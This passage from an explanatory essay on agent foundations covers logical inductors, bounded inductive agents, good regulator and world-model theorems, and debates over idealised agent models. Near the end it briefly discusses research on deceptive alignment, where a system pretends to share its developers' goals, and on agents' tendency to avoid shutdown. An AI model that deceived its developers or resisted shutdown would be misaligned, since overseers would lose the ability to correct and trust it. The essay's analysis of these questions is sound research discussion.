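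A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its prices. This weakens the old standard, under which no bookmaker at all could guarantee the reasoner a loss.

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Let the nth sentence be "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2". This sentence is easy to write down, but proving it means running the program, which we can suppose takes until day 10^(n−1). Imagine a reasoner that prices each of these sentences at 60 cents until its proof appears. A trader can buy one share of the current day's sentence, wait for the proof, and then repeat.

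The trader earns 40 cents each round. At worst it is down 60 cents, while it waits for the first proof. After 100 rounds it is $40 ahead, and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore can't keep pricing the sentences this way. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its price for the nth sentence on day n must approach $1 as n grows, even though the proof arrives much later.

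The traders' orders must also change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price. If its price were below 50 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it. At 50 cents or above, it would be false and they would sell. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices settle so close to 50 cents that no trader can tell whether they are above or below it.

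Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm combines all polynomial-time traders into one large trader, giving each a budget and giving less weight to those later in the list. On day n it looks for prices at which this large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the trader's total gain always stays below $1. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, but the algorithm finds them by brute-force search. Even if prices had to be whole cents from $0 to $1, there would be 101^10, or about 10^20, possible price lists to search for just ten sentences.

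### What returns and what does not

In the long run, a logical inductor satisfies much of the ideal theory. Its prices converge to limits that obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. Becoming certain of the theorems is not hard by itself, since a reasoner that assigned 0 to everything and switched to 1 whenever it saw a proof would also end up certain of exactly the theorems. It is harder to recognise patterns before the proofs arrive, as a logical inductor does with the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2.

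When there is no usable pattern, a logical inductor learns the right frequency. If no efficient method can predict remote digits of pi, its probability that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%. It is also well calibrated, in that about 80% of the sentences to which it gives a probability near 80% turn out to be true, provided that this percentage settles down. The percentage may never settle down if, for example, sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more, and the sentences in each group are all true or all false depending on one unpredictable digit. A probability of 50% is reasonable for every sentence, yet a billion in a row may turn out to be true.

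A logical inductor also comes to trust its own later beliefs. Its present probability for a claim, given that it will later assign the claim a probability above 95%, is roughly 95% or more. It does not keep expecting its estimates to rise, because it would already have raised them.

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from such a reasoner. They designed the algorithm to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, but it turned out to have ten more. They take this as evidence that their criterion captures part of what good reasoning is.

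One property on the list comes from Haim Gaifman, who proposed in 1964 that a reasoner should become certain of a general claim as the examples it has checked approach all the examples. No computable method can do this and also have consistent beliefs in the limit, so giving up unlimited computation means giving up another part of the ideal.

The algorithm also uses resources inefficiently, has no good bounds on how fast its beliefs improve, and includes no procedure for deciding what to do or even what to think about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task needs. Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction as an early attempt,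 and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents it as only one answer to logical uncertainty.

### Adding choice

The obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor, maximising expected utility with its probabilities, fails because the agent would have to judge what would happen if it took actions that it doesn't take. The agent choosing between $5 and $10 faced the same difficulty. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) therefore defines rational choice without such judgements.

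Omniscience is unrealistic, and in some decision problems a deterministic agent cannot both be omniscient and choose the better option. In one example, an agent chooses between a guaranteed payoff of 1/2 and an offer that pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the 1/2 and pays 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent knows what it will choose. If it knows that it will take the 1/2, the offer is worth 1, so it should take the offer instead. If it knows that it will take the offer, the offer is worth 0, so it should take the 1/2.

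Oesterheld and his co-authors' agent faces an endless series of decisions, with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a "boundedly rational inductive agent", or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
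- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and the tests must show rewards falling short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take a certain 0.6 or bet on a distant binary digit of pi, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the certain option and promises 0.6. That option always pays 0.6, so the agent can estimate less than 0.6 only finitely many times. By the first condition, the agent's average reward must reach at least 0.6 in the long run. If the agent can't predict the digits, betting earns only 0.5 on average, so it must take the 0.6 in almost every round. By the same reasoning, the agent takes the certain 1/2 in the example with the self-referring offer.

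The main theorem generalises this argument. Suppose that in each round some option guarantees at least a certain reward, and the agent can efficiently identify both the option and the guaranteed amount. Then a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of the guaranteed amounts. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this to mean that BRIAs are immune to schemes for extracting money from them. A second theorem extends the result to options whose rewards only look random to the agent, such as bets on digits of pi, with the option's average reward replacing the guaranteed amount.

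A BRIA can be built by running an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The winner determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance so that it can keep bidding. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses themselves, but the extra time is necessary. If the agent were as easy to compute as its hypotheses, one of them could always promise a reward of 1 and recommend an option that the agent was not about to choose, and the agent would never test it.

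How long a BRIA takes to become sensible depends heavily on the allowance its hypotheses receive. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, the ith hypothesis receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. If "take the 0.6" is the hundredth hypothesis and its rivals reliably bid 0.5, it can't win a round until it has saved more than 0.5, which takes over 10^2,100 rounds. Replacing n with its square root in the formula still meets the conditions for a BRIA and reduces the wait to about six million rounds.

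A BRIA also cannot plan, because it considers only the reward of the current decision. No one yet knows whether the conditions can be modified to give coherence properties like a logical inductor's. The theory predicts little about how two BRIAs would treat each other in a game, because they can settle into nearly any pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, they could cooperate almost always or betray each other almost always.

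### A standard with no deadline

People usually read these results as an account of how a bounded mind should reason. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced logical induction as a model of "deductively limited reasoning" that "outpaces deduction". Garrabrant and colleagues compare a logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan and, after checking enough of them, began to trust the rest.

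Hardy had to decide within a human lifetime, whereas the theorem puts no limit on how many results are "enough". If the trader in the earlier example starts on day 2, it collects its first 40 cents on day 10, its second 40 cents on day one billion (about 2.7 million years later), and its third on day 10^999,999,999. A cleverer trader would profit sooner, but the criterion includes no deadline for correcting the prices.

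The word "outpaces" also refers to speed measured in days, and the reasoner can do far more computation in a day than any single trader. For moderately hard sentences, the algorithm may do more work on day n than it would take to find the proof. The claim is more convincing for sentences whose proofs lengthen faster than the algorithm's running time grows.

Nothing a reasoner does in a finite time can violate the criterion. If it set absurd prices for a million days and then switched to the algorithm's prices, it would still be a logical inductor, because traders could gain only a finite amount from the absurd prices. Someone who observes a machine for ten years therefore can't establish whether it is a logical inductor. As a description of machines, the criterion has the same weakness as Shah's utility functions over histories, which fit any behaviour.

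It does better as a standard, because it identifies a particular fault that designers can look for in real systems, namely a pattern that an efficient program could profit from forever. But it doesn't rank two reasoners that each have an hour to answer a question. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that a theory of how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem "cannot exist", so they settle for agents that learn in the limit. The ideal result survives in a weaker form, which protects against unlimited losses to efficient traders rather than against every sure loss.

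### Which parts are the beliefs?

Both theories stipulate which parts of an agent are its beliefs. A logical inductor's beliefs are its prices, although the algorithm also contains many traders whose trades could also be read as beliefs. For a real agent, someone has to decide which parts count as its beliefs and preferences, and Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that the ideal theory can't settle this.

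Her main example starts with a diner who is choosing between Xi'an noodles and eggplant and slightly prefers the eggplant. The diner then notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, and she switches to the Xi'an noodles. People often behave this way in experiments, although an option that nobody will choose shouldn't reverse a preference between two others.

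Andrew Howes and colleagues explain the switch by giving the diner fixed, consistent preferences that she can observe only through noisy samples. Noticing that the Xi'an noodles are clearly better than an alternative gives her some evidence of how much she likes them. Aronowitz contrasts this with a model adapted from Thomas Icard, in which the diner's preference *is* her tendency to produce certain samples. Aronowitz compares this second model to a Galton box, in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell curve, although nothing in the box represents the curve.

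Aronowitz sets up the two models to use the same mathematics and predict the same choices, but they differ in how the diner is rational. In the first, her preferences are consistent, but her choices sometimes fail to reflect them. In the second, her choices always reflect her preferences, but these don't form a consistent ranking.

The question doesn't arise for an ideal agent, because decision theory treats the agent only as a link between situations and actions. Aronowitz argues that the agent has no inner workings beyond that link. But relaxing the idealisation even slightly can make inner workings matter. For instance, two types of abstract computer may compute exactly the same functions but differ in speed once each step takes time.

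She doubts that brain data would settle which model is better, since decision theory doesn't specify what a preference would look like in a brain. Simplicity makes hidden preferences the better explanation if someone's choices are almost perfectly consistent, and tendencies the better one if they are erratic. It doesn't help with most people, who are somewhere in between.

The same ambiguity affects the utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models. If a model picks one outcome over another 84% of the time, it may have a fixed preference that its answers reflect with some noise, or its preference may simply be the 84% tendency. On the first reading, the other 16% of its answers are mistakes by the model's own standards, and a developer could correct them by averaging many answers. On the second, averaging would replace the model's preference with a different one.

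## Theorems that capable agents must have world models

A theorist may be able to prove that a successful agent must know something about its surroundings, even if nobody can tell which parts of the agent are its beliefs. Several theorems seem to show this, and people usually describe them as proofs that a capable agent has a "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous. Researchers use it for things such as models that predict the results of actions, programs that generate video and learned simulators. The theorems also define "model" in different ways, and the oldest has the weakest definition.

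### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to show that anyone who wants to control a system has to model it. They thought this would reassure engineers that building a model was not a waste of time. They also concluded that the brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival, must model its environment.

In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator responds with an action R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. For example, a thermostat may face a cold room or a hot one, and can heat it or cool it. The regulator is successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

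H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is 0 if the outcome is always the same.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose a thermostat sometimes heats a cold room and sometimes cools it, with different results. It isn't optimal, because it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always taking the action that leads to the more common one. If two actions lead to the same outcome, the simplest regulator always takes the same one, since alternating between them doesn't lower the entropy. In the theorem, "model" means only that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state.

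A regulator can meet this definition without modelling anything in the ordinary sense. In the proof, it observes the state directly, so it has nothing to infer. A regulator that ignores the state and always does the same thing also meets the definition if doing so minimises entropy. And low entropy can be a bad result. If "too cold" and "too hot" count as one outcome, "uncomfortable", a thermostat wired backwards always produces that outcome, so the entropy is 0.

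A commenter on *Fixing the good regulator theorem* makes the same complaint, using the example of a regulator that does nothing and so reliably leaves the streets full of rubbish. Another commenter replies that a "good regulator" means one that keeps outcomes regular, and that Conant and Ashby explicitly measure success by the entropy of outcomes. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't support the claim about brains, because a brain's success depends on keeping an animal alive, not on making outcomes predictable.

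Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but call these unnecessarily complex. They also remark that "isomorphism" has so many definitions that it might seem possible to make their title true just by adjusting the definition. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that their paper has been cited over 1,700 times and that people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

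### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, first makes the regulator's task harder by showing it only some data X, from which it has to infer the state S. The regulator also maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. If it is optimal and doesn't vary its actions needlessly, its action depends only on the posterior, the probabilities of the possible states given X. But this shows only that the regulator is *equivalent* to one that estimates the state and then acts. It could get from X to the right action in some other way. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this version to outcomes that depend partly on chance, but has the same limitation.

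To show that the regulator must actually store a model, Wentworth gives it a memory and adds four conditions:

1. The regulator makes optimal decisions.
2. Information arrives in two stages, X and then Y, and the regulator has to remember what it needs from X until it decides.
3. It stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
4. Y can set it many different tasks. Whenever two values of X imply different posteriors, there is some Y for which the best actions differ.

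Suppose X is a morning weather reading and S is whether it rains in the afternoon. If the only possible task is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and the regulator carries one when rain is more likely than not, it only needs to remember "yes" or "no", so it can treat a 30% chance of rain and a 40% chance alike. Now suppose Y is an offer to sell it a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the price could be anything. At 35 cents, it should buy the ticket if the chance of rain is 40% and refuse if the chance is 30%, so it has to remember which it was. But it doesn't need to distinguish two readings that both imply 30%. Its memory therefore contains only the posterior probability of rain.

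Here the word "model" is much better justified, because the regulator stores something about the world and uses it later. One commenter suggests treating a neural network's training data as X, its weights as the memory and new inputs as Y. Wentworth expects this to work for most architectures after a careful set-up, but the conditions are strict, and a trained network is rarely optimal and may store much that it never needs. Wentworth also treats this as separate from the question of when a regulator's model mirrors the *structure* of its environment instead of just producing the same outputs.

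### Agents that adapt to changes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to do well after its environment has changed. They do not assume a minimal memory. Their agent makes a single decision, which does not affect the environment. It learns what has changed but gets no practice under the new conditions.

Suppose an agent guesses whether the grass is wet, and scores a point if it is right. The grass is normally wet 20% of the time. An experimenter tells the agent that, with probability q, somebody has soaked the grass with a hose. The chance of wet grass is now q + (1 − q) × 0.2, so an optimal agent switches its guess from "dry" to "wet" at q = 0.375. An observer who sees only the guesses can find this switching point and work backwards to the 20%.

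The same method reveals causes. If the experimenter turns the needle of a barometer to "rain", the switching point stays where it was, because moving the needle doesn't affect whether the grass is wet. If they turn on a weak sprinkler that raises the chance of wet grass to 40%, the switching point falls to about 0.17. Someone who knew only that low barometer readings and wet grass tend to occur together could not have predicted both results.

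Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, an agent's optimal decisions under all such changes determine a complete causal model of everything that influences its utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects the spread of the utility but not its average. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, an observer can still recover an approximate model that may lack some weak causal links. The model's errors grow in proportion to the agent's shortfall when the shortfall is small.

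The main idealisation is that the agent has to cope with every local change to every variable in its environment, and with every random mixture of such changes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent able to handle fewer changes would reveal less of the causal model.

### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The paper uses it to argue against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation because the world is its own best model.

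The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A world model is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities with a known limit on its error.

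The can-collecting robot can illustrate how an observer recovers these probabilities. When it searches on a low battery, it has a 0.3 chance of draining the battery. The observer cannot look inside the robot or watch it search, but can set it goals and see its first action. For some number k, the observer sets a goal that the robot can achieve in either of two ways:

- start by waiting, then make ten searches on a low battery, of which at most k drain it
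- start by recharging, then make ten such searches, of which more than k drain it

The robot can't influence how often the battery drains, so it can only pick the likelier option. Its first action shows which one it picked. The chance that at most two searches in ten drain the battery is 38%, so for k = 2 an optimal robot starts by recharging. The chance of at most three is 65%, so for k = 3 it starts by waiting. The observer sees the switch at k = 3 and estimates the probability as 3/10. Repeating this for each state, action and result gives the whole transition function.

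A less reliable robot may switch too early or too late. If its failure rate is 50%, it may pick an option only half as likely as the other. In this example, it could then switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

In general, write P_ss′(a) for the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and P̂_ss′(a) for the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

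|P̂_ss′(a) − P_ss′(a)| ≤ √[ 2P_ss′(a)(1 − P_ss′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

for any n greater than 1. A goal with ten searches has a depth of 21, and one with a hundred has a depth of 201. For a true probability of 0.3, the largest possible errors are:

| Maximum goal depth | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 201 | 0.048 | 0.065 |

The result therefore weakens gradually as the agent moves further from optimal, and Luo and Chua think this kind of partial relaxation can justify an idealised model. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that is only 1% as successful as the best possible agent still gives an error of at most 0.046 if it reaches that success rate at a depth of 20,001.

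The bound is much less informative about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 10%, the error can be up to 0.0033, more than three times the probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent need not learn about some unlikely transitions. This matters for their suggestion that supervisors could make capable agents safer by extracting world models from them, since some of the events that worry supervisors most may be rare.

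They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the procedure still worked well on average. With goals of depth 600, the mean error fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. But these agents were built to learn a model of the environment and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but it does not show that agents built without a model acquire one.

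### Short-sighted agents and other conditions

Richens and colleagues prove that the result fails for an agent that pursues only goals it can achieve at the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether two actions succeed 2% and 1% of the time or 90% and 80%. If all actions are equally likely to succeed, any choice is optimal, so the agent's behaviour is compatible with every value of a transition probability.

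The theorem about longer-term goals keeps several idealisations:

- The agent observes the full state of the environment.
- The environment has finitely many states, and its probabilities never change.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so nothing it does is irreversible.
- The agent does not choose at random.
- Goals have a precise logical form, and the agent's failure rate applies to every goal the proof uses.

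*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. If the agent may choose at random, the result still holds, but it now requires a failure rate below 50%. This is because an agent that tosses a coin between two mutually exclusive options, one of which is bound to occur, achieves at least half the best possible success rate without revealing anything. The error bound is also weaker, at about 0.074 instead of 0.048 for a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 10%.

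Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The option "at most three of ten searches drain the battery" covers 176 sequences of events, whereas each new goal offers a choice between just two. For example, the observer can ask the robot either to drain its battery on one search or to complete a run of searches without draining it. If the chance of draining the battery on a search is 30%, an optimal robot prefers three safe searches in a row (34%) to one that drains the battery, but prefers the one that drains the battery to four safe searches (24%). From these two choices, the observer can already tell that the probability of draining the battery on a search lies between about 0.276 and 0.318.

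The extension to environments that the agent can't fully observe is harder to interpret. Cifuentes proves that the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the agent picks the likelier option with its first action and then moves at random until it achieves the goal, perhaps without knowing that it has. This strategy works because the goals refer to the hidden states and have no deadline. Cifuentes notes that if goals referred only to its observations, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and that penalising delay might make the theorem false.

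The goals in these proofs are close to bets on how often something will happen, so it isn't surprising that good answers reveal the probabilities. A household robot might cook and clean very well yet do badly at "drain the battery on at most 30 of 100 searches", in which case the theorem would not apply to it. Richens and colleagues answer that their proof needs only n goals of this type, and that other sets of simple tasks would probably work too. The second point is a conjecture, and the case for applying the theorem to ordinary capable machines depends heavily on it.

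A capable agent may also lack causal knowledge. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

### Recoverable information and representations in use

Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy encodes a world model, but they acknowledge that they do not prove the agent uses one to plan. In the story told about these theorems, the agent does consult its world model when it plans. Richens and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that there is "no model-free path to general agents".

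Suppose an engineer who knows the probability is 0.3 gives the robot a table with the correct first action for each value of k. The observer can recover the 0.3 from the robot's choices, even though the robot uses no representation of that probability. The number appears nowhere in the table, and the robot never calculates with it. If the true probability changed to 0.6, the engineer would have to correct the entries for k = 3, 4 and 5 separately.

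A defender can reply that no table could cover every goal. By Cifuentes's count, the number of goals is doubly exponential in their depth. Even with two states, two actions and a depth of 2, there are roughly 10^77. An agent that handled all of them would have to work out its answers from something the goals share, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect internal models in agents with broad abilities and limited memory, and it resembles Wentworth's condition on storage. But the theorem doesn't assume limited memory, and its proof needs only n goals for each transition, which would fit in a short table.

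Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation as having a model. This preserves a version of Conant and Ashby's intuition, although the paper notes that researchers in artificial life have produced many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. Being able to interpret an agent this way is weaker evidence of an internal model than finding a mechanism in the agent. Theorems about preferences raise the same issue, since they can be used to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random.

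The recovered model can also omit some of what the agent knows. An agent may have an accurate model but plan badly with it, so that its choices reveal little about that model. Researchers might then learn more by examining the agent's internal activity.

Researchers need to intervene inside an agent to show that it uses the information that can be recovered from it. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues found a pattern in the model's internal activity that represented the state of the board. When they altered this pattern, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training data. This is good evidence that the model uses the representation. But it represents the current board, whereas the theorems of Richens and colleagues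 concern what each action will lead to.

Richens and colleagues warn that such experiments risk circular reasoning, because an agent that responds consistently to interventions must already have a causal model. The objection applies to a proof that assumes consistency, but an experimenter can measure whether the responses are consistent and may find that they are not.

A researcher could combine the two methods on the robot by first recovering the 0.3 from its choices, then looking for something inside the robot that corresponds to this number and changing it to 0.6. If the robot uses the number as part of a world model, it should switch at k = 6 instead of k = 3, and its plans for unrelated goals that involve searching should change to match. If only one of its answers changed, the robot would be more like the table.

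## Whether agent models need to be relaxed at all

Experimenters can look for a world model inside a language model, but it is harder to say what experiment would bear on AIXI or a logical inductor. Some researchers in agent foundations don't consider this a defect. Their reasons differ from those of philosophers who defend minimal models in physics by arguing that added detail explains nothing more. The researchers expect to apply their theories to real machines, but they disagree with their critics about how much testing a theory needs before then and what unrelaxed models are good for in the meantime.

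### Theory before the machines exist

*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) describes its field as neither mathematics nor science. Mathematicians can prove theorems about anything they like, but researchers in agent foundations want to understand something in the real world. Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. Altair thinks that with AI, researchers already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and have to work out what follows from them. For example, they would like to know what fraction of AI systems will show instrumental convergence.

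Researchers also can't run the most informative experiments, because the powerful agents Altair worries about don't exist yet. He expects such agents to be deadly by default, so nobody should build one just to study it.

Altair models the field on the theory of computation. Computation doesn't depend on the material that carries it out, so once theorists had the right definition, they could prove important results without checking each one against a machine. They also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. If agency is equally independent of its material, a theorist may already have enough data from a lifetime among human agents.

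A critic in the discussion of Altair's essay replies that researchers can run experiments on humans and, very cheaply, on language models. If a theory of agency yields no claims about either, it is unclear why anyone should trust it about the first powerful AI systems. The critic also suspects a selection effect, since people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. Computation may be unusually easy to formalise. Until someone shows that a model fits the problem, the critic argues, its mathematical form makes claims about the world seem more certain than is justified.

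Another commenter defends theory with examples such as Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal", and adds that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic answers that scientists found out which of these ideas were right by doing experiments. The examples show that people can arrive at good ideas by thinking, but not that anyone should rely on such ideas untested.

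Altair largely accepts this. By "experiments" he meant things like running machine-learning code, and he says he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but after more than three years he doesn't have one definite enough to test. His defence is therefore that he needs more time, which is reasonable for unfinished work but doesn't help anyone who already uses theorems about ideal agents to predict what machines will do.

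One participant did make a prediction that he reports came true. He expected language models to be reasonably good, without further training, at predicting sequences from the universal distribution, which weights programs by their length as AIXI does. He calls the connection very loose, and it concerns only the part of AIXI that predicts, not the part that plans for reward.

Agents may turn out to be more like the complex systems that biologists study than like computation. A commenter gives the example of Kleiber's law, which says that an animal's energy use grows roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass. An animal 16 times heavier than another therefore uses about 8 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and his colleagues derived the law from the properties of the networks that distribute resources inside the body, but they already knew the pattern they had to explain.

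### Models that are probably wrong

Hubinger (2022), in *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, argues that a specific model of what happens inside an AI system can make accurate predictions even if it is literally false, as long as it bears some plausible relation to reality. One such model is explicit search, in which the system compares possible plans and chooses the best. Hubinger would always bet that the system does something weirder and more complicated, but that hypothesis covers so many possibilities that it predicts almost nothing, whereas a specific mechanism gives concrete predictions. Hubinger's usual answer to critics of explicit search is to ask them for a better mechanism.

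The value of an idealised agent model depends on how often it is nearly right. Suppose a model assumes that an agent uses explicit search, that this has a 10% chance of being true, and that it would make some behaviour 90% likely. Without the model, we would forecast the behaviour at 50%. If the model is useless whenever it is literally false, it raises the forecast only to 54%. If the model is nearly right in half of the cases where the agent doesn't use explicit search, so that the behaviour is 90% likely in those too, the forecast rises to 72%.

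A commenter makes a similar point about when to trust these models. An agent has to achieve its training objective, which limits what it can do, so many different mechanisms would produce much the same behaviour. For questions with fewer constraints, such as who will control the far future, equally plausible mechanisms give very different predictions. Forecasts of how a machine will behave in situations unlike its training partly share this problem.

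Hubinger also recommends building several independent models and checking whether they agree. He did this with two accounts of how training works, and they gave similar predictions about deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its developers' goals. The method works only if the models are wrong in different ways. Turner and Tadepalli find the same tendency to avoid shutdown in many kinds of agent. But if shutdown is instead represented as four halted states, the tendency reverses in all of them, so their agreement adds little evidence.

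### From analogy to working code

*Modeling versus Implementation* separates two ways of using a theory of agents. Some researchers want to develop their theory until someone can run it as a program. Others, including the essay's author, use a model such as AIXI to draw conclusions about superintelligent agents without planning to build it. A commenter turns this distinction into a range:

1. Researchers prove theorems about the exact algorithm in the AI system, and may even verify the code.
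2. They prove or conjecture theorems about an impractical algorithm that the actual code closely resembles, and have good arguments that the differences don't affect safety.
3. The ideal algorithm inspires the actual one, but heuristics do much of the work. The commenter's example is DQN, which learns with a neural network, and the simpler Q-learning, which can store its estimates in a table.
4. The ideal agent is like AIXI, which is infeasible and has little direct resemblance to the real algorithm, though there is some reason to expect similar properties.

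The commenter adds that results also differ in how well researchers have established the formal statement and how well they can justify its assumptions. Above all, a model shouldn't assume away the core of the problem. The off-switch game arguably does this by giving the robot a correct prior over human preferences.

For safety, the commenter wants theorems as close to the actual code as possible. Looser models can still illustrate threats, help researchers compare approaches and serve as a backup plan. One participant thinks it is unrealistic to do better than loose models, such as theory-inspired algorithms and AIXI-like analogies.

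The commenter suggests that a guarantee could still hold even if part of the system is a heuristic that nobody understands. The heuristic might have to supply a formal certificate with every suggestion, and the rest of the system would check the certificate. Researchers could then try to prove that, whatever the heuristic does, the system is no worse than one that does nothing. Like Carey's proposal for shutdown, this makes the proof depend on a simpler component. Designers would still have to define "no worse" correctly.

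According to *Modeling versus Implementation*, abstract models are good enough to predict why a safety plan will fail, but concluding that a plan will work requires knowing that the model stays accurate as intelligence increases enormously. The essay favours models like AIXI partly because they have "taken the limit" of intelligence. But AIXI takes the limit only of computing power, and it is still modelled as separate from its environment.

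Another commenter disputes the essay's claim that MIRI set out to build agents based on Bayesian decision theory. The commenter says that MIRI's researchers mainly wanted to find out what they were confused about, much as a student interested in rockets might learn physics without yet trying to build one, and that they gave up largely because this work was slow and systems based on language models were arriving too soon. A very unrealistic model can still serve this purpose if it exposes a confusion.

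### Standards for reasoning

Models of how agents *ought* to reason have a different defence. In *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, Roussos (2021) argues that philosophers who represent beliefs with exact probabilities are better understood as building models, which can contain useful falsehoods, than as stating a theory. All the consequences of a theory should be literally true. One consequence here would be that a rational person must be certain of every mathematical truth, but mathematicians who didn't know whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true were not irrational.

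On this account, a model is normative if someone uses it for a normative purpose, such as evaluating or guiding choices. The same assumption can therefore need different defences depending on its use. An economist who assumes that preferences are transitive might argue that departures are negligible, while a philosopher can say that people ought to have transitive preferences, even if many don't.

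However, not every assumption in a normative model is a norm. For instance, a theorist might think that nobody should be less confident of a claim than of something they know implies it. To keep the mathematics simple, the theorist might also assume that the agent knows every implication. Together these assumptions produce logical omniscience, which the theorist need not recommend to anyone. Roussos therefore thinks a model needs a "key", like a map's key, showing users which of its features to apply to real agents.

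The key can also reinterpret an assumption. On one reading Roussos discusses, a rational person may have no view on how likely some claims are, as long as they could fill the gaps without contradiction. The same reading works for preferences. Thornley's egg owner meets this requirement because either of the two utility functions described earlier would fill the gaps. The fruit trader with cyclic preferences does not meet it.

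A philosopher also has to check whether a normative conclusion depends on assumptions that aren't norms. Roussos gives the example of William Gehrlein, who in 1983 simulated elections in which voters were equally likely to have any ranking of the options. He found that majority preferences were more likely to form a cycle in larger electorates. With three options, the probability rises from about 5.6% for three voters to about 8.8% for a very large number. This seemed to show that democracy might be irrational, but cycles are fairly rare in practice.

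Christian List later proved that suitable departures from equal likelihood, however slight, make the probability of a cycle approach zero as the electorate grows. When all rankings are equally likely, each contest between two options is an expected tie, so chance decides the winner. But if each voter has a 51% chance of preferring X to Y, a large electorate will almost certainly have a majority for X. Cycles then persist only if these small expected majorities themselves form a cycle.

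Anyone who reads the permutation counts in the power-seeking theorems as probabilities treats every arrangement of rewards as equally likely, an assumption like Gehrlein's. Their estimate is less fragile than his, since a slight departure from equal likelihood changes it only slightly, but training is meant to make some arrangements much more likely than others.

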